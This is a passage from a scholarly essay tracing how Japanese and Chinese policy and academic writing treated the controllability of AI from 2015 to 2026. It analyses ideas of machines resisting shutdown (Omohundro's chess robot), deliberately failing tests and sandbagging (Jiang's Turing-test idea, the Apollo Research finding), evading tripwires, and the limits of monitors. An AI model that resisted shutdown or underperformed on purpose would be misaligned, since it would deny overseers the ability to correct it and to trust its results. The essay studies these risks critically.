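- *Designing for control.* Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by restricting its access to networks and the outside world or by adding an emergency stop. Motivation control shapes what the system tries to do, through its rules and goals, its procedure for making value judgements and its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour.
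- *Managing control in use.* Someone has to decide who may give a system orders, how to separate parts of a network, and what an AI should do if it is cut off from the people or systems that direct it.

The idea of designing for control came from abroad. Footnotes 107 and 108 cite consecutive passages of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for capability control and motivation control, and footnote 108 also cites a book on the singularity by the British roboticist Murray Shanahan. The interim report had cited the same pages of Bostrom in April. The ministry's examples also follow Bostrom's categories closely. It lists restricted access, limited capability and an emergency stop, which correspond to his "boxing" (confining a machine), "stunting" (limiting its abilities) and "tripwires" (mechanisms that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously).

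Bostrom wrote about superintelligence and considered capability control at best a temporary measure, because a sufficiently clever system might talk or hack its way out of confinement. The ministry applied the same measures to anything from a care robot to a traffic network. The measures are more reliable for such systems, since a care robot is unlikely to outwit its engineers, but the ministry left out Bostrom's warning.

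His warning would have been useful even for fairly ordinary systems, because the two kinds of control can interfere with each other. The report lists an emergency stop under capability control and a reward function under motivation control, but it does not mention that a badly chosen reward can give a machine a reason to prevent the stop. An engineer could provide both and still build a machine that resists being switched off, like the chess robot in Omohundro's example.

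Other parts of the principle came from Japan. For the general demand for controllability, the report cites the ministry's own 2015 study, the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo and the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, together with the Future of Life Institute. Under the separate heading of safety, it recommends "inherent safety", which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. A household robot too weak to injure anyone is inherently safe, even if its off switch breaks. The report credits the idea to a 2014 article by the AI researcher Yuji Ichisugi.

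Under the principle of user support, developers should build in "nudges" that help people choose rationally. But the Japanese experts, like Helbing and his co-authors in the *Digital-Manifest*, also saw a danger in nudging by machines. One of their scenarios, with medium probability and large harm, is a robot that steers its user's decisions by choosing what information the user receives. They did not explain how a developer could tell such steering from the nudges they recommended. One possible test is whether users can see the nudge, switch it off and still get the same information.

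### The G7 proposal and its critics

On 29 and 30 April 2016, two weeks after the interim report, communications minister Sanae Takaichi chaired a meeting of her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu and handed out the eight principles in English. The ministers supported her proposal for an international discussion, with help from the OECD, but did not adopt the principles. On 2 June, seven weeks after the interim report, the Japanese cabinet approved a growth strategy that called for international principles on AI development, with transparency and controllability as examples.

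The main purpose of that strategy was growth, and some people doubted that growth was compatible with rules for developers. Members had asked the conference to consider how the principles would affect competition and whether they were technically feasible. One member compared the task to balancing an accelerator, a steering wheel and a brake.

Companies objected that guidelines were premature. Deep learning had only recently become commercially useful, and nobody could fully explain how a large neural network reached its results. Rules for developers might slow research in Japan while American and Chinese competitors carried on. They would also burden small firms most. Paperwork costing 50 million yen a year, for example, would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 1 billion yen, but only 0.005 per cent for one that earns 1 trillion.

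The Japanese computing press reported in 2017 that Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that was then Japan's best-known deep-learning start-up, had left the ministry's process for this kind of reason. The reported reason is consistent with the other objections, but press accounts are weak evidence of a company's motives, and a company can reject a ministry's guidelines without rejecting human control.

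The objection about timing is weaker for controllability than for transparency. Engineers already knew how to disconnect an AI system from a network, though not how to explain a neural network's decisions, and it is cheaper to plan for disconnection before a product is on sale. The complaint about competitors was a good reason to seek an international agreement, which the ministry was already doing.

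In March 2017 the ministry held a two-day forum in Tokyo with European and American officials, companies and the Future of Life Institute. According to the 2017 draft, participants broadly agreed that controllability was important and that rules should be non-binding. Non-binding rules made agreement easier, since a company could ignore a principle it disliked.

### The 2017 guidelines and the OECD

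On 28 July 2017 the ministry's experts published draft guidelines for international discussion, adding a ninth principle, collaboration between AI systems. In 2016 they had wanted to *ensure* that people could control AI networks, but in the new draft they asked developers to *pay attention* to controllability. The guidelines also do not cover research in closed spaces, such as laboratories and secure test environments.

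The draft is more precise in other respects. It suggests testing systems in a closed space before releasing them, and checking whether people "or other trustworthy AI systems" can supervise them, shut them down, disconnect them or repair them. It names reward hacking as a risk to assess and refers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The ministry's experts had moved on from Bostrom's book to newer work from the English-speaking safety community within about a year of that work's publication.

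The OECD adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them at a meeting in Japan the following month. Neither set kept "controllability" as the name of a principle. The OECD added a clause about overriding and shutting down AI systems only when it revised its text in May 2024, and the clause remains in the current version.

| Text | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
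| Ministry's reports, 2016 | Ensure that people can control AI networks |
| Draft guidelines, 2017 | Pay attention to controllability, including supervision and shutdown |
| OECD principles, 2019 | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" |
| OECD principles, 2024 | Mechanisms so that people can override, repair or safely decommission harmful or misbehaving systems |

Japan helped put common principles for AI on the international agenda, but according to the June 2016 report, the OECD's digital economy committee already intended to study digital technology, including AI, in 2017 and 2018. Japan may have influenced the 2024 clause, since it chaired the ministerial meeting that approved the revision and had led the G7's work on advanced AI the year before. But by then the Bletchley summit had also made loss of control a diplomatic topic, so the clause's resemblance to the ministry's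 emergency stop is only weak evidence of Japanese influence.

The current OECD clause applies when AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Somebody therefore has to notice the problem first, which is difficult if a system hides it or if its supervisors have stopped paying attention. The clause requires the mechanisms only "as appropriate", and the principles are not legally binding. Like the European Parliament's kill switch, the clause does not address a system that resists.

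Japan itself has kept to voluntary rules. In 2024 the government merged the 2017 draft and later guidelines into one set for businesses, and its 2025 law on promoting AI has no penalties for companies.

### Machines that keep the rules themselves

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence approved its ethics guidelines on 28 February 2017, twelve days after the European Parliament's vote. Most of the nine articles address the society's own members. In the fifth, the society asks them to acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control", and in the seventh it asks them to warn the public if they find a danger.

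The ninth article of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's ethical guidelines requires an AI to follow the same guidelines as the society's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of the ethics committee, pointed out that this makes the guidelines recursive, since they also apply to whatever their followers create. The European Parliament had just taken the opposite approach to Asimov's laws, interpreting them as rules for the people who design, produce and operate robots.

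Expulsion from a society would mean nothing to a machine that broke its rules. In practice, the ninth article can work only if developers build AI that follows the other eight, so responsibility returns to the developers. The ninth article is more interesting as a description of a safe machine. An AI that followed the fifth article would have to help keep AI under control, including itself. But the first article asks members to contribute to humanity, and an AI might decide that it could contribute more if nobody switched it off. Metzinger's benevolent machine reasons in much the same way. The guidelines would need to give the fifth article priority over the first.

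Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University who sat on the ministry's subcommittee for the development principles, later criticised the whole discussion. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (2021) ("The true nature of the AI threat argument and the coexistence of people and AI"), he wrote that he had always found it odd to treat controllability as a special problem of AI, because no engineer understands all the code of a modern operating system either. He thought the realistic answer was for AI to monitor AI, which would leave people less and less room to intervene.

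The comparison with operating systems shows that people already depend on machines nobody fully understands, but controlling a machine is different from understanding it, since anyone can restart a computer without having read its code. Monitoring by AI, which the 2017 guidelines also allow, works best when the monitors have different weaknesses. If each of two monitors misses one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same actions, both will still miss one in ten. Companies that train a monitor on the same data as the system it watches will probably get a result closer to the second case.

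Kurihara's best argument is that a group of machines can cause harm even when each one is under control. In his example, many trading programs sell when a share price falls sharply, and a few also sell when they detect many Twitter posts about disasters or terrorism. A burst of such posts makes those few sell, the price falls, and the rest sell almost at once. Every program has done what its owner wanted, but the market has crashed. The crash would have been hard to predict because trading firms keep their algorithms secret. He feared that swarms of armed drones could fail in the same way.

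The ministry had listed the mixing of many AIs on one network as a risk in 2016, but most of its remedies apply to one system at a time. An emergency stop on each trading program would help only if all the owners used theirs at the same time. Stock exchanges deal with the problem by halting all trading in a share when its price moves too far. A similar rule for AI networks would need an operator with the authority to interrupt everyone's systems, and the ministry's reports do not specify who should have it.

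Some of the researchers who advised the ministry also wanted to build the kind of AI that made controllability urgent. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in Tokyo in 2015 and led by Hiroshi Yamakawa, aims to build artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Its central hypothesis is that the brain consists of modules, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus, that machine learning can imitate one by one. Engineers could then connect the imitations as the brain connects the modules. Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Matsuo had started the study group that led to the Initiative, and Yamakawa later joined the ministry's conference.

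The Initiative's supporters hope that people will find a brain-like machine easier to understand and live with than an alien one. An architecture shared with the brain might help engineers work out which part of a machine does what. It does not guarantee good behaviour, since humans can also deceive and want power, and few would agree to be switched off.

The Initiative also favours open development, so that no single company or country owns general AI. A member of the ministry's conference wanted Japan to promote open general AI abroad, and another thought that general AI could put Japan ahead of its rivals. Openness protects against the concentration of power that Ganascia feared, and it lets outsiders look for faults. But it weakens capability control, because nobody can restrict network access or trigger an emergency stop for every copy of a program that anyone can download. Safety would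 then depend mostly on motivation control, which would have to survive changes made by users. The ministry had named such changes as a risk to controllability in 2016.

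## Human standing and state control: China

Chinese officials made "controllable" (*kekong*) a policy term for AI in 2017, but its meaning was vaguer than in Japan's draft guidelines of the same year. By then scholars in Shanghai had been arguing in the press for two years about whether machines could escape human control. The most outspoken pessimist among them was Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also writes about science fiction.

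### Jiang Xiaoyuan's warning

Jiang made his case in Liu Liyuan's feature *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？* (2015) ("Is AI humanity's 'Terminator'?"), which the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* printed on 17 April 2015. *Science and Technology Review*, a Chinese journal, reprinted it later that year for the World Robot Conference. Liu sorted people's worries about AI into three levels. The first is that people may misuse AI or build it badly. The second is that they may depend on it so heavily that computers make every decision and human life loses its meaning. The third is that AI may turn malicious and attack people, as in the *Terminator* films. Liu found malice the most frightening and spent most of the article on it, but gave only one sentence to dependence, the main worry of the French and German critics.

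Jiang first answered the common objection that a machine only imitates people and an imitator cannot surpass its model. He said that no theorem rules out a creation surpassing its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. This refutes the objection but doesn't show that machines will surpass us. Children are also a poor example, because parents do not design their children's minds. Within a year, Google DeepMind provided a better example by building AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that none of its programmers could have beaten.

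Jiang used "strong AI" to mean a machine with roughly the abilities of a person. He thought building one might take decades, but the forecasts he had seen for the step from strong AI to superintelligence ranged from two years to thirty. People would begin to lose control when strong AI arrived and would have none left once there was superintelligence. If the step between them takes only two years, a government that needs ten years to pass and enforce a law has to start eight years before the first strong AI exists to finish by the time superintelligence arrives.

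Jiang also thought the internet had removed a limit that Asimov assumed in his stories. A robot shaped like a person has to fit its brain into a person-sized body, and engineers can only shrink the parts so far. A robot on the internet can use thousands of computers elsewhere to think. It may not need a body at all, since it could order parts online and have someone assemble them, as happens in the American series *Person of Interest*. Liu added a real case from Eindhoven, where four robots in a mock hospital shared what they learned, so that one could use a map of a room that another had scanned. Networking makes an off switch on any single robot less useful, but it also makes the robot depend on data centres, which are large, use a lot of electricity and have owners who can shut them down.

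Jiang's most inventive point concerns the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He said that machines planning to rebel would agree among themselves never to pass, so as not to put people on their guard. A failed test can't show whether he was right, because a machine that fails on purpose gives the same result as one that lacks the ability. But machines did pass once they were able to. In 2025 the American researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, people took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. There is more evidence for Jiang's broader worry that machines might hide their abilities. In 2024 Apollo Research told several models that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove skills from them, and some of the models then did worse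 on purpose.

Jiang had himself played against a chess program that kept learning from expert games on the internet. His share of wins had fallen below 20 per cent, but it rose to 70 per cent after he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases. A rule to learn from any opponent who kept winning could have protected the program. Jiang said he would be alarmed if a program ever wrote such a rule for itself, and he feared that people would not notice until it was too late. Even programs that play better than any human can still have weaknesses like the one he exploited. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, used an unusual encircling tactic to win 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs.

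Liu also interviewed two people who were less worried. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance systems at the University of Cincinnati, said that software doesn't think and that AI can learn only inside its program. He thought a machine might beat one person but would not outdo the combined wisdom of a whole society. His view of software fits older programs better than systems that learn their abilities from data, often surprising their makers. His point about society is stronger, because people do solve hard problems together, but companies can also have thousands of copies of a model work together.

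Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's university with a background in computing, divided the human mind into knowledge, feeling and will. He expected computers to do very well on knowledge within about thirty years, enough to help an ordinary person choose between savings accounts without making a bad mistake. He argued that people's decisions also depend on feeling and will, which come from having a body and living among others. But he was not entirely reassured, because nobody knew what AI would learn, or what values it would form, from the mass of human knowledge with all its conflicting values, and he said people could not control this.

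Most of the alarm in the article comes from abroad. Liu opens with Kurzweil and the year 2045, explains runaway self-improvement with Hawking's warning, and ends the discussion of networked robots with James Barrat. Barrat, whom Liu calls an AI expert, is a documentary film-maker who had interviewed Yudkowsky and Omohundro for a book. The article does not mention Hugo de Garis, who had spread his own warning from Wuhan and Xiamen. Jiang's interpretation of science fiction is more original. He and Mu Yunqiu had just translated an anthology of stories from the journal *Nature*, about ten of them on AI, and he noticed that Western authors seemed to share an unwritten rule that fiction should question what laboratories were doing.

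### Descendants, safeguards and subjects

Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, was not afraid of being replaced by machines. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong AI' change the world?"; Zhai and Peng Xiaoyun, 2016) uses "strong AI" to mean a conscious machine rather than a very capable one. Zhai and Peng held that existing computers, including AlphaGo, have no experiences, and would have none until engineers could build on a quantum-mechanical explanation of the mind. Until then, they argued, a machine could get out of control only in the way that an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear power station can.

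Zhai and Peng argued that a conscious machine, by contrast, would be a person and deserve the same rights and respect as anyone else. If people created such machines without designing their individual traits, they would have found a new way to reproduce, and the machines would be humanity's evolved descendants. In their view, if these descendants rose up and conquered their ancestors, it would be another of history's many conquests and would not end humanity any more than the earlier ones did.

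Earlier conquests offer little comfort, since many of the conquered died or were enslaved. Zhai and Peng's condition about design also counts against their conclusion, because developers put a great deal of effort into shaping how a model behaves, and by that standard they are manufacturing it. Nine years later, Richard Sutton compared AI to offspring, which raises the same problem of what happens to people who are still alive.

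Zhai and Peng took their question from abroad. They cite the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in six notes, along with Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an article by Dan Faggella, who later argued for a "worthy successor". They developed their answer from Zhai's work on consciousness and virtual reality, which goes back to a 1998 book. For the near future, they worried more about a few people secretly using technology to take away others' freedom and dignity. They wanted research to stay open to public view and to involve philosophers and artists early enough for them to object.

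In a 2016 article in the journal *Philosophical Trends*, Du Yanyong, who worked at the same Shanghai institute as Jiang, distinguished between internal and external approaches to AI safety. Internal approaches build ethical rules into the machine or limit its uses, autonomy and intelligence. External approaches focus on the people around it, for example by making scientists more responsible and having authorities assess the risks. The Japanese communications ministry was drawing up a similar list that year. Limiting intelligence is the hard choice, because a company that accepted the limit would give up what it sells. *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突？* ("How should we understand the ethical conflicts of AI?"), by Xie Hongming and colleagues (2019), cites Du's 2015 work on robots alongside Bostrom's book as a source of the concern about AI ethics.

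Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an essay on the "forking of intelligence" in 2016, but he became known on this subject through an essay published in April 2018. In it he wrote that AI might bring the irreparable end of humanity, or "at least the end of human history". Jeffrey Ding, a student at Bostrom's institute, introduced the 2018 essay to English readers two months later. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* lists four of Zhao's near-term worries: the choices of self-driving cars, unemployment, weaker ties between people, and AI weapons. For the long term, Zhao proposed three conditions under which a superintelligence might be safe.

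One is energy so plentiful that people and machines have no reason to fight over it. But no supply is enough for something that keeps growing. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times as much. A machine civilisation that started at our level and doubled its consumption every year would need the Sun's entire output after 44 years. Abundance would delay the conflict, and the delay might still be worth a lot.

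Another condition is that the AI contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. This is one of Bostrom's tripwires, and a machine could get around it by writing a new program for another computer instead.

The remaining condition is political. Zhao had long argued for a world order based on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", in which nobody is a foreigner and no state gains by defeating another. Such an order would remove the competition that, in Truong's theory of succession, makes stopping impossible. Zhao's proposal at least addresses the right obstacle, but the world would first have to overcome the rivalry between states and then trust the resulting single authority.

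### Losing the place of the one who sets values

Zhao's phrase "at least the end of human history" points to a loss that people could survive. Liu had mentioned such a loss in 2015, writing that people who leave every decision to computers lose their position as the *subject* (*zhuti*). In the Marxist philosophy that Chinese students learn at school, the subject is the being that forms purposes and remakes the world to suit them, and everything else is material or a tool. Marx wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect builds the house in his mind before he builds it in reality.

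So far only people have decided what counts as good, useful or worth doing on a large scale. The worry is that a superintelligence might set its own purposes and that, because it would be more capable than people, those purposes would determine the course of history. People might then be healthy, safe and well fed, but they would live in a world arranged around aims they had not chosen.

This differs from extinction. A machine could take humanity's place without killing anyone, by looking after people as a kind owner looks after a dog. Humanity could also die out without being replaced, for example after an asteroid strike. The idea is closer to the wider term "existential risk", which Bostrom defined in 2002 as an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. But a flourishing civilisation of machines is also intelligent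 life that originated on Earth, so it might count as a success by that definition, whereas Zhao would count it as a disaster. He and Zhai disagree on this point.

The loss of humanity's place as value-setter is harder to distinguish from a loss of control. As with Metzinger's benevolent machine, people who can reject a machine's advice and switch it off still make the final decision. If they can't, they have lost their place even if the machine's values are excellent. So the argument gives a reason to keep control even when nobody expects to be hurt, but it doesn't add a separate danger.

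The premise that people set their own values also overstates how freely individuals choose them. Most people take their values from parents, religion and the state, and someone who is not allowed to question the official values publicly has already lost much of this freedom to other people. Humanity as a whole can change its mind over a few generations, and the usual example is slavery.

Other Chinese philosophers thought humanity could keep its place or share it. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), accepted that AI challenges the unique standing of the human intellect and might one day dominate or even exterminate people. He was still optimistic, because people become more intelligent as they invent and improve AI, and can now consciously take part in their own evolution. But they would have to keep up with machines that can copy what they have learned to other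 machines in minutes, while each child has to start from the beginning.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolutionary theory and game theory in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a society of one intelligence to a society of many") to argue that people and AI could live in harmony. In a special issue that Du organised, Xia Yonghong proposes replacing "value alignment" with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

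Game theory supports mutual recognition only while each side has something to offer. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with people and values each year's gain 5 per cent less than the previous year's. Peace is then worth about 20 units to it. If it cares only about such gains, it will keep the peace as long as seizing everything would bring less than that. Once it can do for itself whatever people do for it, peace is worth almost nothing to it. Mutual recognition would then have to come from the AI's values, so people would still have to solve the alignment problem.

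Yuan Wei (2021) also used Marxist vocabulary, but to deny that AI could rule humanity. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: ruling humanity or serving it?"), he replied to Zhao, Hawking and Kurzweil that AI cannot be a subject. He argued that its activity has no purpose, creativity or self-awareness, so it is only "machine 2.0" and cannot rule anyone. In his view, the danger comes from who owns AI. Under capitalism it throws workers out of their jobs and feeds wars, while under socialism the remaining risks are small and "controllable".

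Yuan's claim that AI can't find a method beyond its algorithm has not held up, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His argument about ownership is partly right, because owners decide who gains from automation. But a badly chosen goal leads a machine to do the same things whoever owns it, so a state-owned power company whose AI resists being switched off has the same problem as a private one.

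Zhai, Yuan and Zhao disagree about nearly everything else, but their arguments all depend heavily on whether a machine could become conscious or a subject. But Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even though it is neither conscious nor a subject.

### AlphaGo and the case for going ahead

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player, by three games to none in Wuzhen. Go is a Chinese game more than two thousand years old, and the defeats mattered to people who had never read about superintelligence. Dominic Barton (2017), who headed the consultancy McKinsey, discussed the first match in *中国人工智能的未来之路* ("The road ahead for AI in China"), a paper for a forum of officials and executives. He wrote that the match had set off anxiety about jobs and even a fear that people would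 build intelligent machines they could not control. He went on to recommend AI as a new source of growth for a country that was running out of young workers.

Experts mostly tried to calm people. Deng Zhidong (2016), in *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived"), said the singularity had not come, because machines had become good at perception but not yet at understanding or invention. The Fudan Development Institute's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Witnesses a Bright Prospect* (2016) assured readers in the rest of its title that "Human Being Is in Ultimate Control of the Whole Course". Fears also came from abroad. In April 2017 Hawking told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

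On 8 July 2017 Jiang debated the matter in Shanghai with Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University. In his lecture that day, which *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017) printed, Wei listed "technology out of control" as one of four social risks of AI, along with unemployment, lost privacy and unequal access. He meant drones and driverless cars that fail or that hackers take over. He thought machines were still too limited for anything worse. For example, he said a computer would certainly break down if asked in ordinary words how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage of 10 animals with 30 legs in total, a puzzle that current chatbots can solve.

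The newspaper published the discussion that followed as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017) ("AI: sprint for originality while applying the ethical 'brakes'"). It was blunter than anything in the official documents. Jiang compared AI to a tiger cub that people keep because it is still too small to eat them. Wei admitted that while a risk is small or still manageable, researchers think mainly about whether they can make the technology work. He favoured a law like the one on cloning, with a brake at the point where machines begin to imitate human consciousness. Lin expected governments to spend heavily on conscious robots. On extinction, he thought it equally likely that humans would destroy the robots or be destroyed by them.

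Jiang asked why, then, anyone would build them. Lin answered that American and British scientists would carry on if China stopped, and China would be weak and at the mercy of others, as it had been a century before. Jiang accepted this. He put AI in a class of controversial technologies that a country has to develop anyway, and said China should approach military AI as it had approached its nuclear weapons.

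The comparison with nuclear weapons fails if an AI escapes its makers' control, which was Jiang's greatest worry. China's bomb protects the country because a rival who fears retaliation won't attack, so building one is a reasonable response to an enemy who controls its own weapons. An AI that has escaped its makers may not fear retaliation, and a Chinese AI with the same fault would only add a second danger.

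Jiang was more persuasive about jobs. AI experts often said that new jobs would replace the old ones, but they also said that AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs. He asked whether the new jobs were part of that 90 per cent. If they are, only 10 of every 100 new jobs are left for people, and a town that has lost 90 jobs to machines needs 900 new ones to replace them. He then said that mass unemployment would make society unstable and eventually lead AI to destroy humanity, but he gave no reason why instability would lead to that.

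Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Beijing who had run Google's Chinese business, thought the real danger from AI was economic. In June 2017 he wrote in the *New York Times* that questions about superhuman machines were interesting but not pressing, since such machines might not arrive for hundreds of years, if ever. He expected AI to destroy vast numbers of jobs while its profits went to a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. He thought other countries would have to depend economically on whichever of the two supplied their AI, accepting subsidies for their unemployed in return for letting the foreign companies keep profiting there.

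*人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Does AI threaten humanity? Opinion is polarised"; Zhu Yehua, 2017) reported on the article and also quoted Chinese experts, who were calmer. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said workers would change roles and supervise the machines. Lee's timetable for superhuman machines now looks much too slow. His point about dependence has held up better. Such dependence is also a kind of loss of control, because a country cannot direct the AI it relies on if somebody else owns it.

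### What the 2017 plan meant by "controllable"

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for a new generation of AI on 20 July 2017. The plan was dated 8 July, the day of the Shanghai debate, and aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo probably helped to win support for the plan, but the planning did not begin with it. According to Deng's interview, ministries were already drafting a three-year programme for AI in the spring of 2016. In the same year, the engineer Pan Yunhe made the case for "AI 2.0" in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), basing it on the spread of the internet, sensors and big data.

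The plan asks officials to reduce risks as far as possible and ensure the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. In the near term they should pay attention to jobs, and in the long term to the effects on social ethics. The plan also mentions privacy, economic security, social stability and the norms of international relations, but its list of risks does not include a machine that resists its operators. "Controllable" here describes the development of AI, meaning the whole industry, which the state is to keep within bounds.

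Chinese regulators had already used the phrase "safe and controllable" for years about foreign technology. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase can also be translated as "secure and controllable". In 2014 the banking regulator wanted about 75 per cent of banks' information technology to be secure and controllable by 2019, which foreign companies took as an order to buy Chinese products. The regulator suspended the rules in 2015 after the companies complained. In this sense, a product is controllable if no foreign supplier can spy through it, switch it off or refuse to repair it.

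The plan also discusses control over people at length. It describes AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, because it can detect changes in what groups think and feel and let the authorities respond early. A city's traffic system shows how much the meanings of control differ.

| What is under control | Control | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine | An operator can stop the system and reverse its last orders | It ignores the operator, or nobody can tell that it has gone wrong |
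| The supplier | The city can repair the system with Chinese parts | A foreign government bans the sale of replacement chips |
| Society | The police use its cameras to break up a protest early | A crowd gathers before anyone notices |

A city could completely control its residents and the supplier and still be unable to stop the machine. The 2017 plan deals most with the industry, and almost as much with the supplier and society. It lists high-end chips and core algorithms among the things China lacked. It also calls for research on ethics, a code of conduct for designers and ways of dealing with emergencies, which could apply to a machine that behaves in unintended ways. But controllability as the Japanese ministry understood it is at most a small part of the plan.

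### From the plan to the present wording

Chinese official statements about controlling AI became clearer afterwards. In 2018 the computer scientist Gao Wen briefed the Politburo on AI, and Xi Jinping repeated the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" at the meeting. A few weeks later the legislature's website carried a lecture on AI's social impact by another scientist, Tan (2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). In 2019 a committee under the science ministry published principles stating that people should be able to audit, supervise and trace AI systems. In 2021 it added ethical norms under which people may stop an AI system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control". The European Parliament had demanded this in almost the same words in 2017, and the Chinese norms are no more precise about how to achieve it.

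There was still little academic work on the danger. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), called it a field that urgently needed opening up, and doubted that ethical codes or self-regulation by companies could contain strong AI. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021) ("Technical countermeasures for the safety risks of strong AI"), Gao and his colleagues traced the risk to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that might be uncontrollable. They proposed judging a system by its capability, motivation and behaviour, and one of their remedies is "motivation selection", as in Bostrom's book. The paper belongs to a project on making AI safe and "self-reliant and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*), the standard phrase for independence from foreign suppliers, so the same budget covered fears of a superhuman machine and of an American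 embargo.

According to *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese scholars became more pessimistic after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips. Two of them expect generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots". At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi asked for a self-reliant and controllable system of AI hardware and software, and also for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. He used "controllable" first to mean freedom from foreign suppliers and then to mean protection against the technology's own risks.

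China has separate AI rules that serve state control of society. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment. A chatbot can satisfy these rules and still deceive its users about other things. But the rules give officials practice in testing models before release, which they would need for dealing with any other danger.

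Official texts now also address the fear that machines could escape control. In September 2024, a national standards committee issued a safety framework that does not rule out AI acquiring resources, copying itself, seeking power and competing with people for control. The 2025 version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. Most of these ideas had been standard in the English-speaking safety community for years. The Bletchley declaration, which China had signed, mentions problems of control only in general terms. The draft AI ethics rules that *Xinmin Evening News* (2025) described list "controllable and trustworthy" among five things a review must check. Companies and universities would have to keep logs of data, algorithms and models so that reviewers can find at what stage something went wrong and who was responsible.

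In late 2026, China's official wording still includes "safe, reliable and controllable" and "always under human control", alongside the older demand for self-reliance. Superintelligence is no longer an embarrassing subject. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence for the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

*从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"; Weng Chunlu, 2025) is about how China could avoid an AI "Chernobyl". Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, recommends safety thresholds, spare capacity, planning for the worst, and transparency about algorithms and data. The comparison is a good one for a state that puts so much weight on control. Soviet engineers had learned in 1983 that the emergency stop on that type of reactor could briefly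 raise its power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the button in 1986.

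## How far the writing travelled: languages, translations and citations

Lem, Truong, Zybertowicz and Zhao all wrote about people losing control to machines, but English-speaking AI safety researchers rarely cited them. Language explains only part of this, because researchers also overlooked several outsiders who wrote in English.

### Three reference lists

Three accounts of the field, all by people inside it or close to it, show how little of this writing reached it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk appeared in a physics journal in 2015, and Burden and colleagues published their history in 2023. The table counts every work in the first two reference lists and every numbered note in the third, and sorts them by the work's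 original language, so an English translation of a Polish book would count as Polish.

| Account | Items counted | First appeared in another language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muehlhauser's timeline, 2012 | 35 works | 1 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, 2015 | 314 works | 0 |
| Burden and colleagues' history, 2023 | 82 notes | 0 |

The one exception is *R.U.R.*, the Czech play of 1921 in which Karel Čapek's robots destroy humanity.

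Counting references misses ideas that reached researchers through conversation. Sotala and Yampolskiy thank Alexei Turchin for his comments and Olle Häggström for organising the event that led to the survey's publication, but cite neither of them. Muehlhauser's timeline also stops at 1993, too early to include Truong or Metzinger. Omissions are not necessarily due to a language barrier, since Muehlhauser and Burden both leave out Norbert Wiener, whose 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose appeared in English in *Science*.

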